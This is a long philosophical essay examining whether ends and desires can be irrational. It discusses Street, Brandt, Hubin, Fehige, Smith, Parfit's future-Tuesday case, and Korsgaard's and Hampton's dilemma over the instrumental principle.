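Ana's cousin Marco has no affection for his brother and cannot reason his way to caring about him. On Bernard Williams's account, Marco therefore has no reason to ring him. John McDowell, in *Might There Be External Reasons?* (1995), replies that Williams assumes people can come to see a reason correctly only by deliberating correctly. McDowell points out that people usually learn what matters through their upbringing, and that someone whose upbringing failed in this respect might need something more like a religious conversion. Neither upbringing nor conversion is a process of reasoning, but either might bring people to see reasons they already had.

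Suppose that Marco's brother falls seriously ill, and Marco spends a week at his hospital bedside because nobody else can. By the end, Marco cares about his brother and is ashamed that he never rang, though no argument led him to feel this way. On McDowell's view, the week could have helped Marco see his reasons better, much as removing cataracts improves a patient's sight without any argument.

However, a change for the worse may feel just the same as an improvement. Tom, who learned to take pride in the life of a gang, also believes that he now sees something he used to miss. An eye surgeon can test whether an operation worked by asking the patient to read an eye chart. To say that Marco's view has improved and Tom's has not, McDowell needs some standard for getting reasons right. The possibility of conversion does not prove that such a standard exists, but it does show that if one does,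 a desire that did not come from reasoning can meet it or fall short of it. Failing to meet the standard would not mean that Marco was irrational before his brother fell ill, just as a person with cataracts is not irrational because she cannot see.

### When an origin counts against a value

Some philosophers think a non-rational origin can make a value suspect. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. For example, people nearly everywhere think they have reason to help their family, and ancestors who tended to look after their relatives left more descendants than those who tended to attack them. Street thinks selection mostly worked on unreflective tendencies of this kind, some of which chimpanzees seem to share, and that these tendencies then shaped people's considered judgements.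 She suggests that if humans had evolved to be more like lions, men might often have felt that killing children who were not their own was called for. She admits that the details are speculative.

Street argues against realism about value, the view that some truths about what is valuable do not depend on anyone's evaluative attitudes. She asks realists how natural selection is related to these truths. If it is unrelated to them, forming values under its influence is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We would reach the truth only by luck, so most of our values would probably be wrong.

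Street agrees that careful reflection has changed people's values a great deal, but she argues that it cannot be relied on to correct them. In her view, people can test a value only against other values, together with the non-evaluative facts. If natural selection distorted the values they started with, it also distorted the ones they use for the test.

Realists can instead say that natural selection favoured ancestors who recognised what was really valuable. Street calls this the tracking account, and thinks there is a better explanation. Caring about relatives led people to feed and protect them, which would have helped their families survive whether or not people had any independent reason to do it. This explanation is simpler, because it doesn't need truths about value that are independent of what people value. Street also thinks it is clearer and better explains why people have the particular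 values they do.

Street finds it far-fetched that people's values are mostly wrong, so she concludes that realism is false, not that people should give up their values. If what is valuable depends on people's evaluative attitudes, there was no independent truth for natural selection to lead them away from.

Realists have several replies. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a particular claim about value is true and the other side if it is false, and concludes that the dilemma gives them nothing new to worry about. A course handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), describes the common reply that Street's argument would also undermine realism about reasons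 for belief. Many people find it much harder to accept that their reasons for belief depend on their own attitudes than that value does.

Whoever is right, Street's argument doesn't support step 3. Ana's conviction that she has reason to look after her brother's interests is the kind of judgement Street has in mind. If there are independent truths about what is worth caring about, the conviction's evolutionary origin may be a reason to doubt it, and doesn't protect it from criticism. If there are no such truths, Ana can't have failed to recognise them, but that would also be true if she had reached her conviction by reasoning. Street's own view also allows such convictions to be criticised. She describes a version of antirealism on which a person is wrong about her reasons if her judgement would not survive reflection on all her values together, and a judgement can fail that test whatever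 its origin.

### The claim that no standard exists

A Humean's best response is to stop relying on the origin of desires. He can say that original desires are beyond rational criticism because there is no standard of reason they could fail to meet. This would support step 4 without step 3, whether or not Jane reasoned her way to loving music.

Hubin defends a view of this kind, on which original desires have causes, contents and consequences, but there are no reasons for them. Most people want to avoid pain and hardly anyone wants to turn on taps for its own sake, so the first desire is easier to understand. But Hubin thinks neither desire has any further rational foundation. If lacking one made a desire irrational, wanting to avoid pain would be irrational too. A realist will answer that what pain is like is a reason to avoid it, and she need not cite any further desire to say so.

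Hubin does not deny that some things are desirable in themselves from a moral or an aesthetic point of view. But he points out that it is easy to construct a standard that condemns any given set of desires. One could invent a standard by which Ana is at fault for having no interest in taps. A critic must therefore show that reason requires people to accept the standard she uses. Even if there were a single true standard of what is desirable, Hubin thinks it would be more natural to call a desire that failed it mistaken than irrational. Similarly, a person whose evidence was misleading can hold a false belief without being irrational. He grants that this may be a quibble about words.

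This position leaves no rational grounds for criticising even ends that seem plainly irrational. Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, gives several examples, including John Rawls's man who wants nothing more than to count blades of grass, and the last years of the billionaire Howard Hughes, who lay drugged in a dark, dirty room watching old films. Some scholars have tried to show that Hume could criticise such ends, for example by appealing to what he says about calm passions. Piper argues that the texts do not support them, and that Hume meant what he said. In a later book, *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, she adds that a Humean can at most call these ends pathological.

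Hughes's way of life may have frustrated other things he wanted, and a Humean can criticise him for that. The man who counts blades of grass is a harder case, since he wants nothing more and may be perfectly content. A Humean has to say that he is odd, or that his life is sad, but that he is not irrational. Pigden describes Hume's similar attitude to the "sensible knave", who is honest except when he can profit by cheating. Such people may be repellent, but they need not be irrational. This view is not obviously wrong about the man who counts grass either. Many people who call him irrational might be satisfied with "odd" if someone pointed out the difference.

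Hubin's demand for a justification also applies to his own standard. He calls the gambler irrational because she fails to act in the way she can expect to satisfy her desires. If she said she did not care about acting that way, he would presumably still call her irrational. So he too accepts a standard of reason that applies to people whether or not they want to meet it. He therefore cannot reject a standard for ends merely because it does not depend on what the agent wants. Hubin says it is up to his opponents to propose a theory on which original desires can be irrational, and that philosophers can then judge it on its merits.

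## Standards by which an end might be criticised

According to step 4 of the argument, ends are not open to rational criticism. Philosophers who deny this have looked for a standard in the facts a person would have to face, in how her desires fit together, and in the things she wants.

Hubin sets a demanding test for anyone who criticises an original desire. They must show that it can be "rationally impotent", meaning that someone could have it without any reason at all to act on it. He leaves open whether a desire could have a fault that only weakens the reason it gives. He also allows that fleeting desires with no values behind them may give no reasons, and suggests that "intrinsic valuing" might be a better name for what he has in mind. His view therefore protects Ana's attachment to her brother from criticism more securely than a passing wish to see how a television episode ends.

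### Desires that would not survive the facts

The American philosopher Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire irrational if a person would lose it after repeatedly picturing the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at suitable times. Hubin gives the example of a man who wants children but would stop wanting them if he pictured the dirty nappies, sleepless nights and endless squabbles often enough. His desire is irrational by Brandt's test.

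Brandt thought that many desires come from learning by association, and that facing the facts could undo this learning. He listed four ways a desire's origin can be faulty. Some desires began with a false belief, as when a girl wrongly thinks her parents will be ashamed of her unless she becomes a doctor, and years later wants to be a doctor for its own sake. Others come from a culture rather than from experience. A boy may look down on manual work because everyone around him does, although he has never tried it. People also generalise from untypical examples, so a child who was once knocked over by a dog may dislike all dogs for life. Early deprivation can also make a desire too strong, so someone who grew up poor may go on hoarding money long after he has enough.

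People often trust one of their own desires less when they discover a history like this behind it. Brandt's test explains why without a list of things worth wanting, which should appeal to Humeans. On this test, a desire's history can matter as a clue that the desire may depend on ignorance, even if history alone never makes a desire irrational.

But Brandt's test does not always give the same result as the list. The hoarder's habit may be so ingrained that he could study his bank balance every morning for a year and still want more. His desire would then be rational by Brandt's test, even though its history is just as bad.

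Hubin objects that a desire can fail the test for reasons unrelated to whether it is worth acting on. Suppose a man wants tripe for dinner, but would lose his appetite if he kept picturing where tripe comes from. He may just be squeamish, which is no reason not to order it while he still wants it. A woman might not want to spend her life with her partner if she knew every thought he had ever had. Since she will never know them, it is hard to see why this should count against staying with him.

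Facts clearly matter when someone wants a thing as a means. Hubin imagines a friend who wants to buy shares in Megamotors to make money, and does not know that the price is about to crash. She would lose this desire if she knew, and she ought not to act on it. But Hubin points out that the fact that she would lose the desire does not explain why she ought not to act on it. She ought not to buy the shares because she would lose money on them, and she wants to make money.

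Hubin concludes that the important question is whether someone should keep a desire after picturing all the facts, not whether she would. Picturing them might cause an electrochemical disturbance in her brain that wiped out all her desires, but this would not show that any of them had been irrational.

The factory-farm footage that some students watched in their ethics class raises the same problem. One student may stop wanting meat because she cannot stand the sight of blood, and another because she realises how much the animals suffer. Both students' desire for meat gets the same result on Brandt's test. Many people would say that only the second student has learned something that counts against eating meat. That judgement requires a view about which facts are reasons, or at least which facts bear on the student's other desires.

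To exclude irrelevant facts, Brandt counted information as relevant to a desire only if it affects the desire because of its content and would not affect every desire in the same way. Hubin replies that thinking vividly about Nazi atrocities might put him off his dinner while strengthening his desire to oppose fascism. Under Brandt's test, the atrocities would then count as relevant to whether he should want dinner.

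Brandt also tried to explain why anyone should care about his test. He thought that most people prefer to have desires that pass it, and that desires that fail it tend to leave people worse off. But he admitted that this argument does not work on someone who cares about neither happiness nor avoiding inner conflict. Hubin can accept all of this, because Brandt's argument makes the test's authority depend on what people already want.

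Fehige holds that vivid thought, in which one fully represents something to oneself, reveals what one wants and does not change it. He discusses Henry Richardson's story of a politician who plans to help homeless people in order to impress voters. As the politician thinks the plan through, their condition appals him, and he ends up wanting to help them whether or not he gets elected. Richardson says that the politician has adopted a new end, whereas Fehige says that he has discovered what his ends are. Fehige asks in what sense anyone can want a thing if he would stop wanting it as soon as he considered it a little more closely.

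If Fehige is right, people can be wrong about what their ends are and can correct themselves by thinking carefully, but this thinking never shows them that an end was irrational. This describes the politician well if he was always kind but had been too busy to notice. Suppose, though, that he had never felt anything for homeless people until that afternoon. Fehige would have to say that he already cared about them because he was disposed to feel something for them if he thought about them properly. The claim that thinking only reveals desires then seems true mainly because of how Fehige defines desires.

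### Desires that do not fit together

A critic can also judge a desire by the agent's other desires. In an example from Wallace and Kiesewetter, someone's desire for leisure interferes with her professional success, which matters more to her. She can conclude that she should give leisure less weight without appealing to any outside standard. Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, develops this idea by placing conditions on all of a person's preferences together. One condition, transitivity, requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C.

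A person can easily break this condition by following a rule that sounds sensible. Suppose Ana is choosing between three holiday cottages. She cares equally about the view, the quiet and the garden, and she prefers one cottage to another if it is better in more of these respects.

| | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| View | A | B | C |
| Quiet | B | C | A |
| Garden | C | A | B |

Cottage A has a better view and a better garden than B. B has a better view than C and is quieter, and C is quieter than A and has a better garden. Ana therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose she has booked A, the letting agency charges £1 for each change, and she is willing to pay £1 to switch to a cottage she prefers.

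| Change on offer | Preference she acts on | Her booking afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A to C | C over A | C | £1 |
| From C to B | B over C | B | £2 |
| From B to A | A over B | A | £3 |

After three changes, each of which she preferred to make, Ana has the cottage she started with and is £3 poorer. If her preferences stay the same, the agency can do it again.

Ana might foresee the loss and refuse the first change. She would keep her money, but whichever cottage she chose, she would still prefer another. The lost £3 illustrates this problem, which she would have even if no letting agency ever took advantage of it.

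The criticism applies to Ana's three preferences as a set, since a sensible person could hold any two of them. She can fix the problem by giving up any one of the three. Wanting any of the cottages does not violate transitivity either. Hubin's rough proposal is that a person prefers one thing to another when her desire for it is stronger. On that proposal, if Ana's desires for the cottages had fixed numerical strengths, her preferences could not form a cycle, because the first desire would have to be stronger than the second, the second stronger than the third, and the third stronger than the first. Her problem comes from how she compares the cottages, not from how much she wants any one of them.

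A Humean can accept this kind of criticism without giving up much. Someone who would rather count blades of grass than eat, and would rather eat than see his friends, has consistent preferences as long as he would also rather count grass than see his friends. Even the demand for coherence is open to dispute. Decision theorists usually also require completeness, which means that for any two options a person must prefer one or be indifferent between them. Ana may be unable to rank closeness with her brother against her career, and it is far from obvious that this would make her irrational. Wallace and Kiesewetter warn that these conditions may be less innocuous than they seem.

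### Unity and agreement

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith makes the stronger claim that a set of desires becomes more rational as it becomes more unified, much as a set of beliefs improves when a general theory explains many separate observations. Suppose Ana wants her brother, her mother and an old school friend to be happy, each for their own sake. She notices what these desires have in common and comes to want everyone close to her to be happy. This general desire makes sense of the particular ones and may also lead her to care about an aunt she has neglected. On Smith's view, she has reasoned her way to a new original desire, and a desire that would not fit into a unified set is open to criticism.

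Smith thinks that what a person has reason to do depends on what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. He adds that if there are such reasons, all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in the same circumstances. He takes the agreement that moral arguments sometimes produce as an encouraging sign that they would converge, though he does not claim to have proved it.

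If Smith is right that fully rational people would converge on the same ends, an end can be irrational whatever the agent happens to want. Fully rational people would have given up some ends and acquired others, and anyone's ends could fall short of theirs.

The comparison with beliefs is of limited help. Further observations may show that one of two equally coherent theories is wrong, but it is unclear what could show this about two equally coherent sets of desires. If Street is right that people can test values only against other values and ordinary facts, a person who starts out caring mostly about honour and one who starts out caring mostly about comfort could both make their desires as coherent as possible and still disagree for ever.

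Unity is also a doubtful test of whether desires are rational. A woman who loves opera, football and beekeeping does not seem less rational than one who loves only opera. The man who wants only to count blades of grass has about as unified a set of desires as anyone could have. Smith can reply that rationality also requires a person to consider a wide range of possible ends before settling on a unified set. But the man could consider them all and still prefer to count grass.

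A Humean can easily explain why moral arguments produce agreement. People who argue with one another usually already have much in common. Most care about their families, dislike pain and resent unfair treatment, so an argument can often show one of them that a particular opinion conflicts with something he already cares about. Such agreement is weak evidence that people who started with nothing in common would also come to agree.

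Wallace and Kiesewetter mention Alex Worsnip's related worry about theories like Smith's. If full rationality is only coherence, some fully rational person may want nothing but to count blades of grass, and the theory implies that he has no reason to do anything else. A defender could avoid this by defining a coherent person as someone who also has some concern for other things. But she would then be relying on a view about what people have reason to want, and the theory was supposed to derive that view from coherence.

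### A saucer of mud and a roomful of radios

Other critics assess the object of the desire. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud and, when asked what for, says he just wants it. Anscombe thinks we cannot understand him until he tells us what is desirable about having the mud. The philosopher Richard Norman, whom Hubin quotes, goes further and calls such a desire irrational. He argues that when people have a reason to get what they want, the reason is whatever makes it desirable, and wanting it adds no further reason. If he is right, someone who wants mud but sees nothing desirable about it has no reason to get any.

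Hubin calls the person who wants mud Scarlet, and explains that her desire is baffling partly because we do not know what would satisfy her. She might want to own the mud because she thinks ownership confers honour, or to hold it because she believes it wards off poltergeists. Even if we knew that she wanted to keep this saucer of mud with her at all times, for no further purpose, we would not understand her in the way we would if she told us that it came from her old home and reminded her of it. Hubin accepts this, but says that we fail to understand Scarlet, not how fetching the mud could be rational for someone who wants it.

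Fehige also thinks it is rational for Scarlet to carry mud around, if she first checks two things. Carrying it must not frustrate her other desires, such as a desire not to be stared at, and the thought of having the mud must please her when she represents it fully.

Norman may be right that "because I want it" is often a poor answer when someone asks why they should do something. If Ana were explaining why she rings her brother, she would talk about him, not about her desire to ring. But a Humean can accept that people rarely think about their own desires when they decide what to do. It does not follow that the things they do think about would still be reasons for them if they had no such desires.

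Warren Quinn's *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993) challenges the idea that desires themselves give reasons. Many philosophers define a desire as a state that disposes someone to bring something about. Quinn imagines a man who is disposed to turn on radios but sees nothing good about their being on. Quinn thinks this disposition explains why the man keeps turning on radios but gives him no reason to do it. If desires are only dispositions of this kind, they give nobody a reason for anything. Quinn concludes that people have reason to act because of the good they see in what they do.

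Fehige agrees with Quinn that a mere disposition gives no reason to act. If scientists discovered that a quivering gland made him do something, he says, the quivering would not be a reason for him to do it. But he thinks this shows only that a mere disposition is not a desire. On his account, the man wants the radios on only if the thought of their being on would please him, or the thought of their being off would displease him. If neither thought affects him, he is more like a thermostat than a person with an end.

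This answer seems right about the man as Quinn describes him, but it is less clear what to say if the man does take pleasure in the thought of every radio being on. A critic can suggest that the pleasure now gives him his reason, and that pleasure is good whether or not anyone wants it. Fehige can reply that the thought of something can please a person who expects no pleasure from the thing itself. Someone might be pleased to think that flowers will grow on his grave, although he knows he will not be there to enjoy them. If he has a reason to arrange for the flowers, his own future pleasure cannot provide it. But the critic can still say that it is fitting to want flowers on one's grave and not fitting to want every radio on.

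Shemmer (2013), in *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination*, defends a different Humean view, on which a desire gives reasons only if it is intrinsic, fully informed and endorsed by the agent. Following Michael Bratman, he holds that an agent endorses a desire when the agent adopts a policy of treating it as a reason, is prepared to act on that policy and has no other policies that conflict with it. A man who finds himself reaching for radios but has no such policy therefore has no reason to turn them on. He could have a reason if he adopted the policy, because on this view endorsement does not require an earlier reason.

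Shemmer also observes that cases like these have settled little. John Rawls saw nothing irrational in a life plan built around counting blades of grass, and James Lenman is not persuaded by the saucer of mud example. Their opponents find the same cases decisive. The examples count against the simplest Humean view, on which any disposition to act gives a reason. Versions that require a feeling or an endorsement can deny that the radio man has a reason to act, but they have to accept that Scarlet has one.

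### Agony on a future Tuesday

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit describes a man who cares greatly about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He minds pain as much as anyone when Tuesday comes, but beforehand he would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than mild pain next Wednesday. He has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays, and he knows how bad the agony will feel.

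This case is harder for a Humean than the saucer of mud. Critics of Scarlet have to say that mud is not worth wanting, and she may not see why she should agree. Parfit's man already cares about avoiding pain, except on one day of the week, and the day makes no difference to how the pain feels. Parfit says "preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational".

Hubin first points out that Parfit is criticising a pattern of concern rather than a single desire. This is fair but may not help much, since Hubin accepts that a Humean will want to defend patterns of concern too. His main reply is that whether something is arbitrary depends on one's point of view. The fact that a pain will be mine and not yours may be arbitrary from a moral point of view, but it is not arbitrary from the point of view of my own interests. Parfit would have to show that reason requires everyone to adopt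 a point of view from which the day of the week is arbitrary. If Parfit said that this point of view was not itself arbitrary, Hubin would ask what standard he was using to judge that.

Hubin also thinks that Parfit asks too much of the man. The man cannot give a reason for caring less about Tuesdays, but if he could, his indifference would derive from some further concern and would not be original. Before we demand a reason from him, we should be sure that we could give one for caring about every day equally. Parfit could give the realist's answer that the way agony feels is a reason to avoid it, and that agony feels just as bad on a Tuesday as on a Wednesday.

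Sharon Street defends the man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a critic's blog post, reports that she distinguishes two interpretations of the case. On one of them, the man's preferences change at midnight, and he regrets the agonising operation he cheerfully booked for Tuesday. Street observes that his earlier and later selves would be in conflict, with the earlier ones trying to make sure that the Tuesday self suffers. On Monday, for example, he might have to hide the painkillers from himself. Much of what seems irrational about him may come from this conflict.

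The conflict might be removed if the man does not mind the pain on Tuesday either, but then it is unclear that he is in agony, since agony seems to involve minding what one feels. Alternatively, he might scream throughout the operation while still thinking that he had chosen well. People sometimes take this attitude to a painful race or a visit to the dentist, though they usually have something to gain from enduring the pain.

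Street thinks that a person who was indifferent to future Tuesdays could be perfectly coherent, and that he would be very strange but not mistaken about his reasons. This fits her antirealism about value, and she regards it as a contingent fact that no human being values things this way. Her reply is attractive partly because it explains why people's intuitions about him may be unreliable. Nobody has met anyone like him, and it takes effort to imagine a whole life in which Tuesdays mattered so little. But some people imagine him as clearly as they can and still think he has a reason to avoid agony on a future Tuesday.

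A Humean could also criticise the man without disagreeing with Street about value. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe a view on which rational people aim to satisfy the desires they expect to have over their whole lives, not just those they have now. On Monday, the man knows that on Tuesday he will desperately want the pain to stop. If that future desire counts, his own desires alone give him a reason to avoid the operation. Fehige assumes for simplicity that future desires count, though he warns that the truth may be more complicated. But a Humean who counts future desires has to explain why reason requires the man to give weight to desires he does not yet have. Parfit asked why, if reason requires this, it should not also require him to give weight to other people's desires.

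### Desires that nobody has a reason to keep

Parfit and Jonathan Dancy have an argument against Humeans that does not rest directly on strange cases. In Shemmer's version, a desire cannot give anyone a reason to keep that very desire, and someone who has no reason to keep a desire has no reason to act on it. So a desire that rests on no independent reason gives her no reason to act. Humeans think that original desires rest on no such reasons, so if the argument works, original desires cannot give reasons.

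Shemmer accepts the second premise. Suppose Scarlet's only reason to fetch mud is that she wants it, and she has no reason to go on wanting it. She could then drop the desire as rationally as she could fetch the mud, and her reason for fetching it would disappear. But a reason is not supposed to be something one can rationally get rid of in this way. Shemmer therefore rejects the first premise and claims that a desire that gives a reason to act also gives a reason to keep the desire. On this view, Scarlet's desire for mud is part of who she is, and it gives her a reason to stay that way.

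Parfit thinks this is clearly false, since wanting to be in pain next week would hardly be a reason to go on wanting it. Shemmer replies that for most people such a desire gives no reasons of any kind, because it conflicts with their policy of ignoring fleeting desires that will cause them future discomfort. He suggests that Parfit's intuition comes from experience of people like this. But Parfit could ask us to imagine someone who fully endorsed the desire. Shemmer allows that it might give such a person reasons, so he and Parfit still disagree about strange cases.

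Darwall (2003), in *Desires, Reasons, and Causes*, rejects the Humean view but thinks that a similar argument by Dancy fails. Humeans say that reason does not tell people which desires to have. They can still accept that a person who already has a desire has a reason not to abandon it, since abandoning it works against satisfying it.

Darwall thinks that desires usually respond to reasons that do not depend on them. He wants to understand the nature of reasons, for instance, because he sees this understanding as worth having, whether or not he wants it. Unlike Dancy, he thinks that a desire can sometimes add a reason. He imagines a middle-aged woman whose parents are still trying to make her eat her broccoli. Her not wanting it is a reason for them to leave her alone, and also for her to leave the broccoli. When she was one year old, her not wanting to eat something healthy was no reason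 in itself for them to stop trying. Darwall thinks that her preference has weight now because she is an independent person who deserves respect, including her own. So one can believe that desires give people reasons without believing that all reasons come from desires.

### The case for instrumentalism

Hubin defends the Humean view mostly by arguing that it is plausible to begin with and that Brandt, Norman and Parfit give no good reason to abandon it. He also emphasises how much criticism of ends it allows. John Stuart Mill thought that people who aim only at their own happiness are unlikely to find it. If so, a Humean can say that someone with that aim ought rationally to develop other interests. Fehige adds that people can have good reason to get rid of desires that they cannot satisfy, such as unrequited love. In both cases, the reason for changing a desire comes from the person's desires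 as a whole.

Fehige also argues for instrumentalism from a claim about welfare. He thinks that nothing can make a person's life go better unless it matters to her in some way. Sunshine does nothing for someone who is indifferent both to it and to everything that comes with it. Pleasure matters to people, but so does getting what they want. Suppose a writer struggles through her last months to finish a book, hoping that people will read it after her death, and someone throws the manuscript away as soon as she dies. Fehige thinks that this harms her, although she will never feel the harm. Since he also holds that everyone wants pleasure, he concludes that welfare consists in the fulfilment of desires.

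He then argues that it is irrational for people not to do what they believe is best for them. If what is best for them is what best fulfils their desires, the rational thing to do is whatever they believe will best fulfil those desires.

This last step is doubtful. A father who gives up a career he loves to look after a sick child may believe that he is not doing what is best for himself, and few people would call him irrational. Fehige can say that the father wants his child to be well, so looking after the child fulfils his desires and is best for him after all. But "best for him" then covers everything he cares about, and it is no longer obvious that he would be irrational not to do what is best for him. Even if Fehige is right that people have reason to fulfil their desires, he would need a further argument to show that they have no other reasons.

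A second argument starts from a man with toothache. He wants to get rid of the pain, he knows that only an aspirin will help, and taking one would not interfere with anything else he wants, yet he sees no point in taking it. Fehige regards this as a worse problem than the toothache. He then imagines another man, for whom taking an aspirin would fulfil none of his past, present or future desires. It is hard to think of a reason for this man to take it. Fehige concludes that we are strongly inclined to infer reasons from desires, and the absence of reasons from the absence of desires.

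Both cases fit the Humean view, but they also fit the view that pain gives everyone a reason to avoid it, since the first man is in pain and the second presumably is not. To tell the two views apart, we need a case in which what a person wants differs from what seems worth wanting. If Ana's cousin Marco could easily comfort his lonely brother, but doing so would fulfil none of Marco's own desires, Fehige must say that Marco has no reason to do it. Many people would find this harder to accept than the claim about the aspirin.

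Fehige's third argument appeals to tolerance. He says it would be presumptuous for a theory of rationality to approve of collecting stamps but disapprove of collecting coins. He thinks that reason, like the state, "should be neither dictatorial nor discriminatory", and he extends this tolerance to people who want to count grass, keep mud or drink paint. But someone who isn't an instrumentalist can also approve of collecting both stamps and coins, since they may well think that a great many things are worth wanting, including most hobbies. Tolerance is also a good policy for people who are unsure which ends are worthwhile, even if some ends are not.

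### What a Humean can accept

A Humean can accept any criticism that draws on a person's own desires and the facts about how to satisfy them. He can tell Hubin's friend not to buy the shares, and he can tell someone that pursuing one of her ends is keeping her from other things she cares about more. Like Fehige, he can also say that she is mistaken about what her ends are. He can offer Brandt's test as advice to people who want desires that would survive exposure to the facts, but he has no grounds for imposing it on anyone else.

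Transitivity, like the standard by which Hubin criticises the gambler, applies to people whether or not they want to meet it. But transitivity constrains only how preferences fit together, not what people should care about, so a Humean can accept it too. Smith's demand for unity goes further, but it leads to agreement about ends only if something besides coherence rules out the people who would otherwise keep disagreeing.

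A critic needs reasons that do not depend on desire to claim that the tripe-lover's desire should survive learning the facts and the meat-eater's should not, whatever else they want. The critic also needs such reasons to claim that mud is not worth having for its own sake, or that agony on a Tuesday is worth avoiding even for a man who does not yet mind it. Wallace and Kiesewetter make a similar point about theories that tell people to satisfy only some of their desires. A Humean can exclude desires that depend on false beliefs, but he gives up the Humean view if he excludes well-informed desires because their objects are bad.

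Step 4 is therefore too broad. A person's ends can be part of a combination that breaks a rule of reason, and Humeans can accept this. They deny that a single end, considered apart from everything else she wants, can break such a rule because of what it aims at. The strange cases, especially future Tuesdays, make this denial uncomfortable, but none of them refutes it unless we assume that some things are worth wanting or avoiding regardless of what anyone wants.

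## Whether it is irrational not to take the means to an end

Even if no end is irrational in itself, a person might still be irrational in how she acts on it. Step 5 of the argument denies that an agent who fails to act on her values is irrational on account of those values. The simplest test is a case with one end and one means, in which the agent keeps the end, knows what achieving it takes, and doesn't do it.

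### The man who does not want the painting

A man who wants to buy a Picasso but does not recognise the one in front of him needs only a true belief. Smith also considers a man who wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting in front of him is one, but still has no desire to buy it. Hume would have to trace any fault in this man to a belief. But the man's beliefs may all be true, and he may be excellent at drawing conclusions from them. He can work out that buying this painting would get him what he wants.

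Smith compares this to a failure to draw an obvious conclusion. If Ana believes that her brother is at home whenever his car is outside, and that his car is outside, but does not believe that he is at home, her thinking has gone wrong, even if he has gone out on foot. She has not moved from two beliefs to the third that follows from them. The man in front of the Picasso has similarly not moved from a desire and a belief to a further desire. Smith concludes that there are standards for forming desires that do not reduce to standards for forming beliefs.

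The exact standard is harder to state. Smith first says that someone who wants an end and believes he can achieve it by doing something ought to want to do that thing. But Smith wants money and believes he could get it by killing his wife and collecting the insurance, and he is hardly irrational for not wanting to kill her. In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay describes a man who values world peace but believes the only means to it is slaughtering half the world's population. The man may despair of world peace, but he does not have to stop valuing it.

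Finlay therefore thinks the principle has to be about intentions. Someone can want something without being committed to bringing it about, but someone who intends an end has made that commitment. So the instrumental principle requires people to intend the means they believe necessary to the ends they intend. The man who values world peace does not violate it, because he has not resolved to bring peace about. The art lover violates it if he has resolved to buy a Picasso today, believes this is the only one for sale, and does not intend to buy it.

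### True irrationality

Korsgaard, in *Skepticism about Practical Reason*, uses "true irrationality" for failing to respond to a reason one recognises, for example by not choosing an obvious and readily available means to one's end. Someone who drinks petrol because he takes it for gin has only made a mistake. Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, explains why Korsgaard thinks Hume cannot allow for true irrationality. On Hume's view, if someone is not moved to take the means to an end, she does not really want the end or she wants something else more. On this view, an art lover who wanted a Picasso but doesn't buy one must have lost interest in owning it or prefer to keep his money, and neither is irrational.

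Korsgaard replies that we can imagine a creature that could work out how to achieve its ends but was not motivated by what it worked out. Nagel raised a similar puzzle about a thirsty person at a vending machine. Thirst makes people want to drink, but it is not obvious why it should also make them want to put a coin in a slot.

In *Motivation to the Means*, Finlay argues that the desire for the end is enough to explain this. He thinks wanting an end partly consists in being motivated towards whatever one believes to be a means to it. If a creature believed that putting a coin in the slot would get it a drink, but felt no pull towards doing so, it would not want the drink. This is plausible, and it implies that Smith's original case is impossible, since his man wants a Picasso but has no desire to buy the one in front of him. But a person can feel some pull towards doing something without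 intending to do it. So even if Finlay is right about desire, someone could still intend an end without intending the means.

### A dilemma for the Humean

Unlike Hume, most present-day Humeans accept the instrumental principle. Korsgaard and another American philosopher, Jean Hampton, argued in the 1990s that Humeans are not entitled to accept it.

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Korsgaard argues that the principle of taking the means to one's ends binds people only if there are also principles that direct them to adopt certain ends. According to the Humean, it is not irrational for the art lover to stop wanting a Picasso and start wanting a saucer of mud. It is then puzzling why it would be irrational for him to keep wanting the Picasso but not take the means to get it. Similarly, if the urge of Quinn's radio man gives him no reason to turn on a radio, it is hard to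 see how it could give him a reason to buy batteries for one.

Hampton argued that the instrumental principle is already a norm that holds independently of desire, because it applies to people whether or not they want to meet it. The standard by which Hubin criticises the gambler applies in the same way. Finlay quotes her remark that however much an "ought" of this kind depends on a desire, "it is still not the same as a desire". Many Humeans reject objective values because they see no place for them in a scientific picture of the world. Wallace and Kiesewetter point out that such a picture would seem to have no place for the instrumental principle either.

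Hampton's argument works against Humeans who object to every norm that does not depend on desire. But a Humean can accept one such norm without accepting others. Smith notes that the instrumental principle concerns what people should want given their other desires, whereas a moral norm applies whatever they desire. He concludes that Hume, who accepted no principles of practical reason, and Kant, who derived morality from them, were both extremists. Korsgaard's half of the dilemma remains, because a Humean who is entitled to accept the instrumental principle must still explain why neglecting an optional end is a fault.

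### A desire to take the means

A Humean might try to avoid the dilemma by basing the principle on a desire. Perhaps nearly everyone has a general desire to take the means to their ends, which natural selection could easily explain. Finlay objects that the principle would then not apply to anyone who lacked this desire, even though such a person would seem clearly irrational.

The American philosopher James Dreier, in *Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality* (1997), argued that even if someone had a desire to take the means to his ends, it would not lead him to take them unless he already followed the instrumental principle. Suppose the art lover is never moved by the thought that something is a means to one of his ends, and we give him this desire. Buying the painting would now satisfy it as well as his desire for a Picasso. But that only makes buying the painting a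 means to two of his ends, which does not move him. Giving him a third desire, to satisfy the second, would leave him in the same position.

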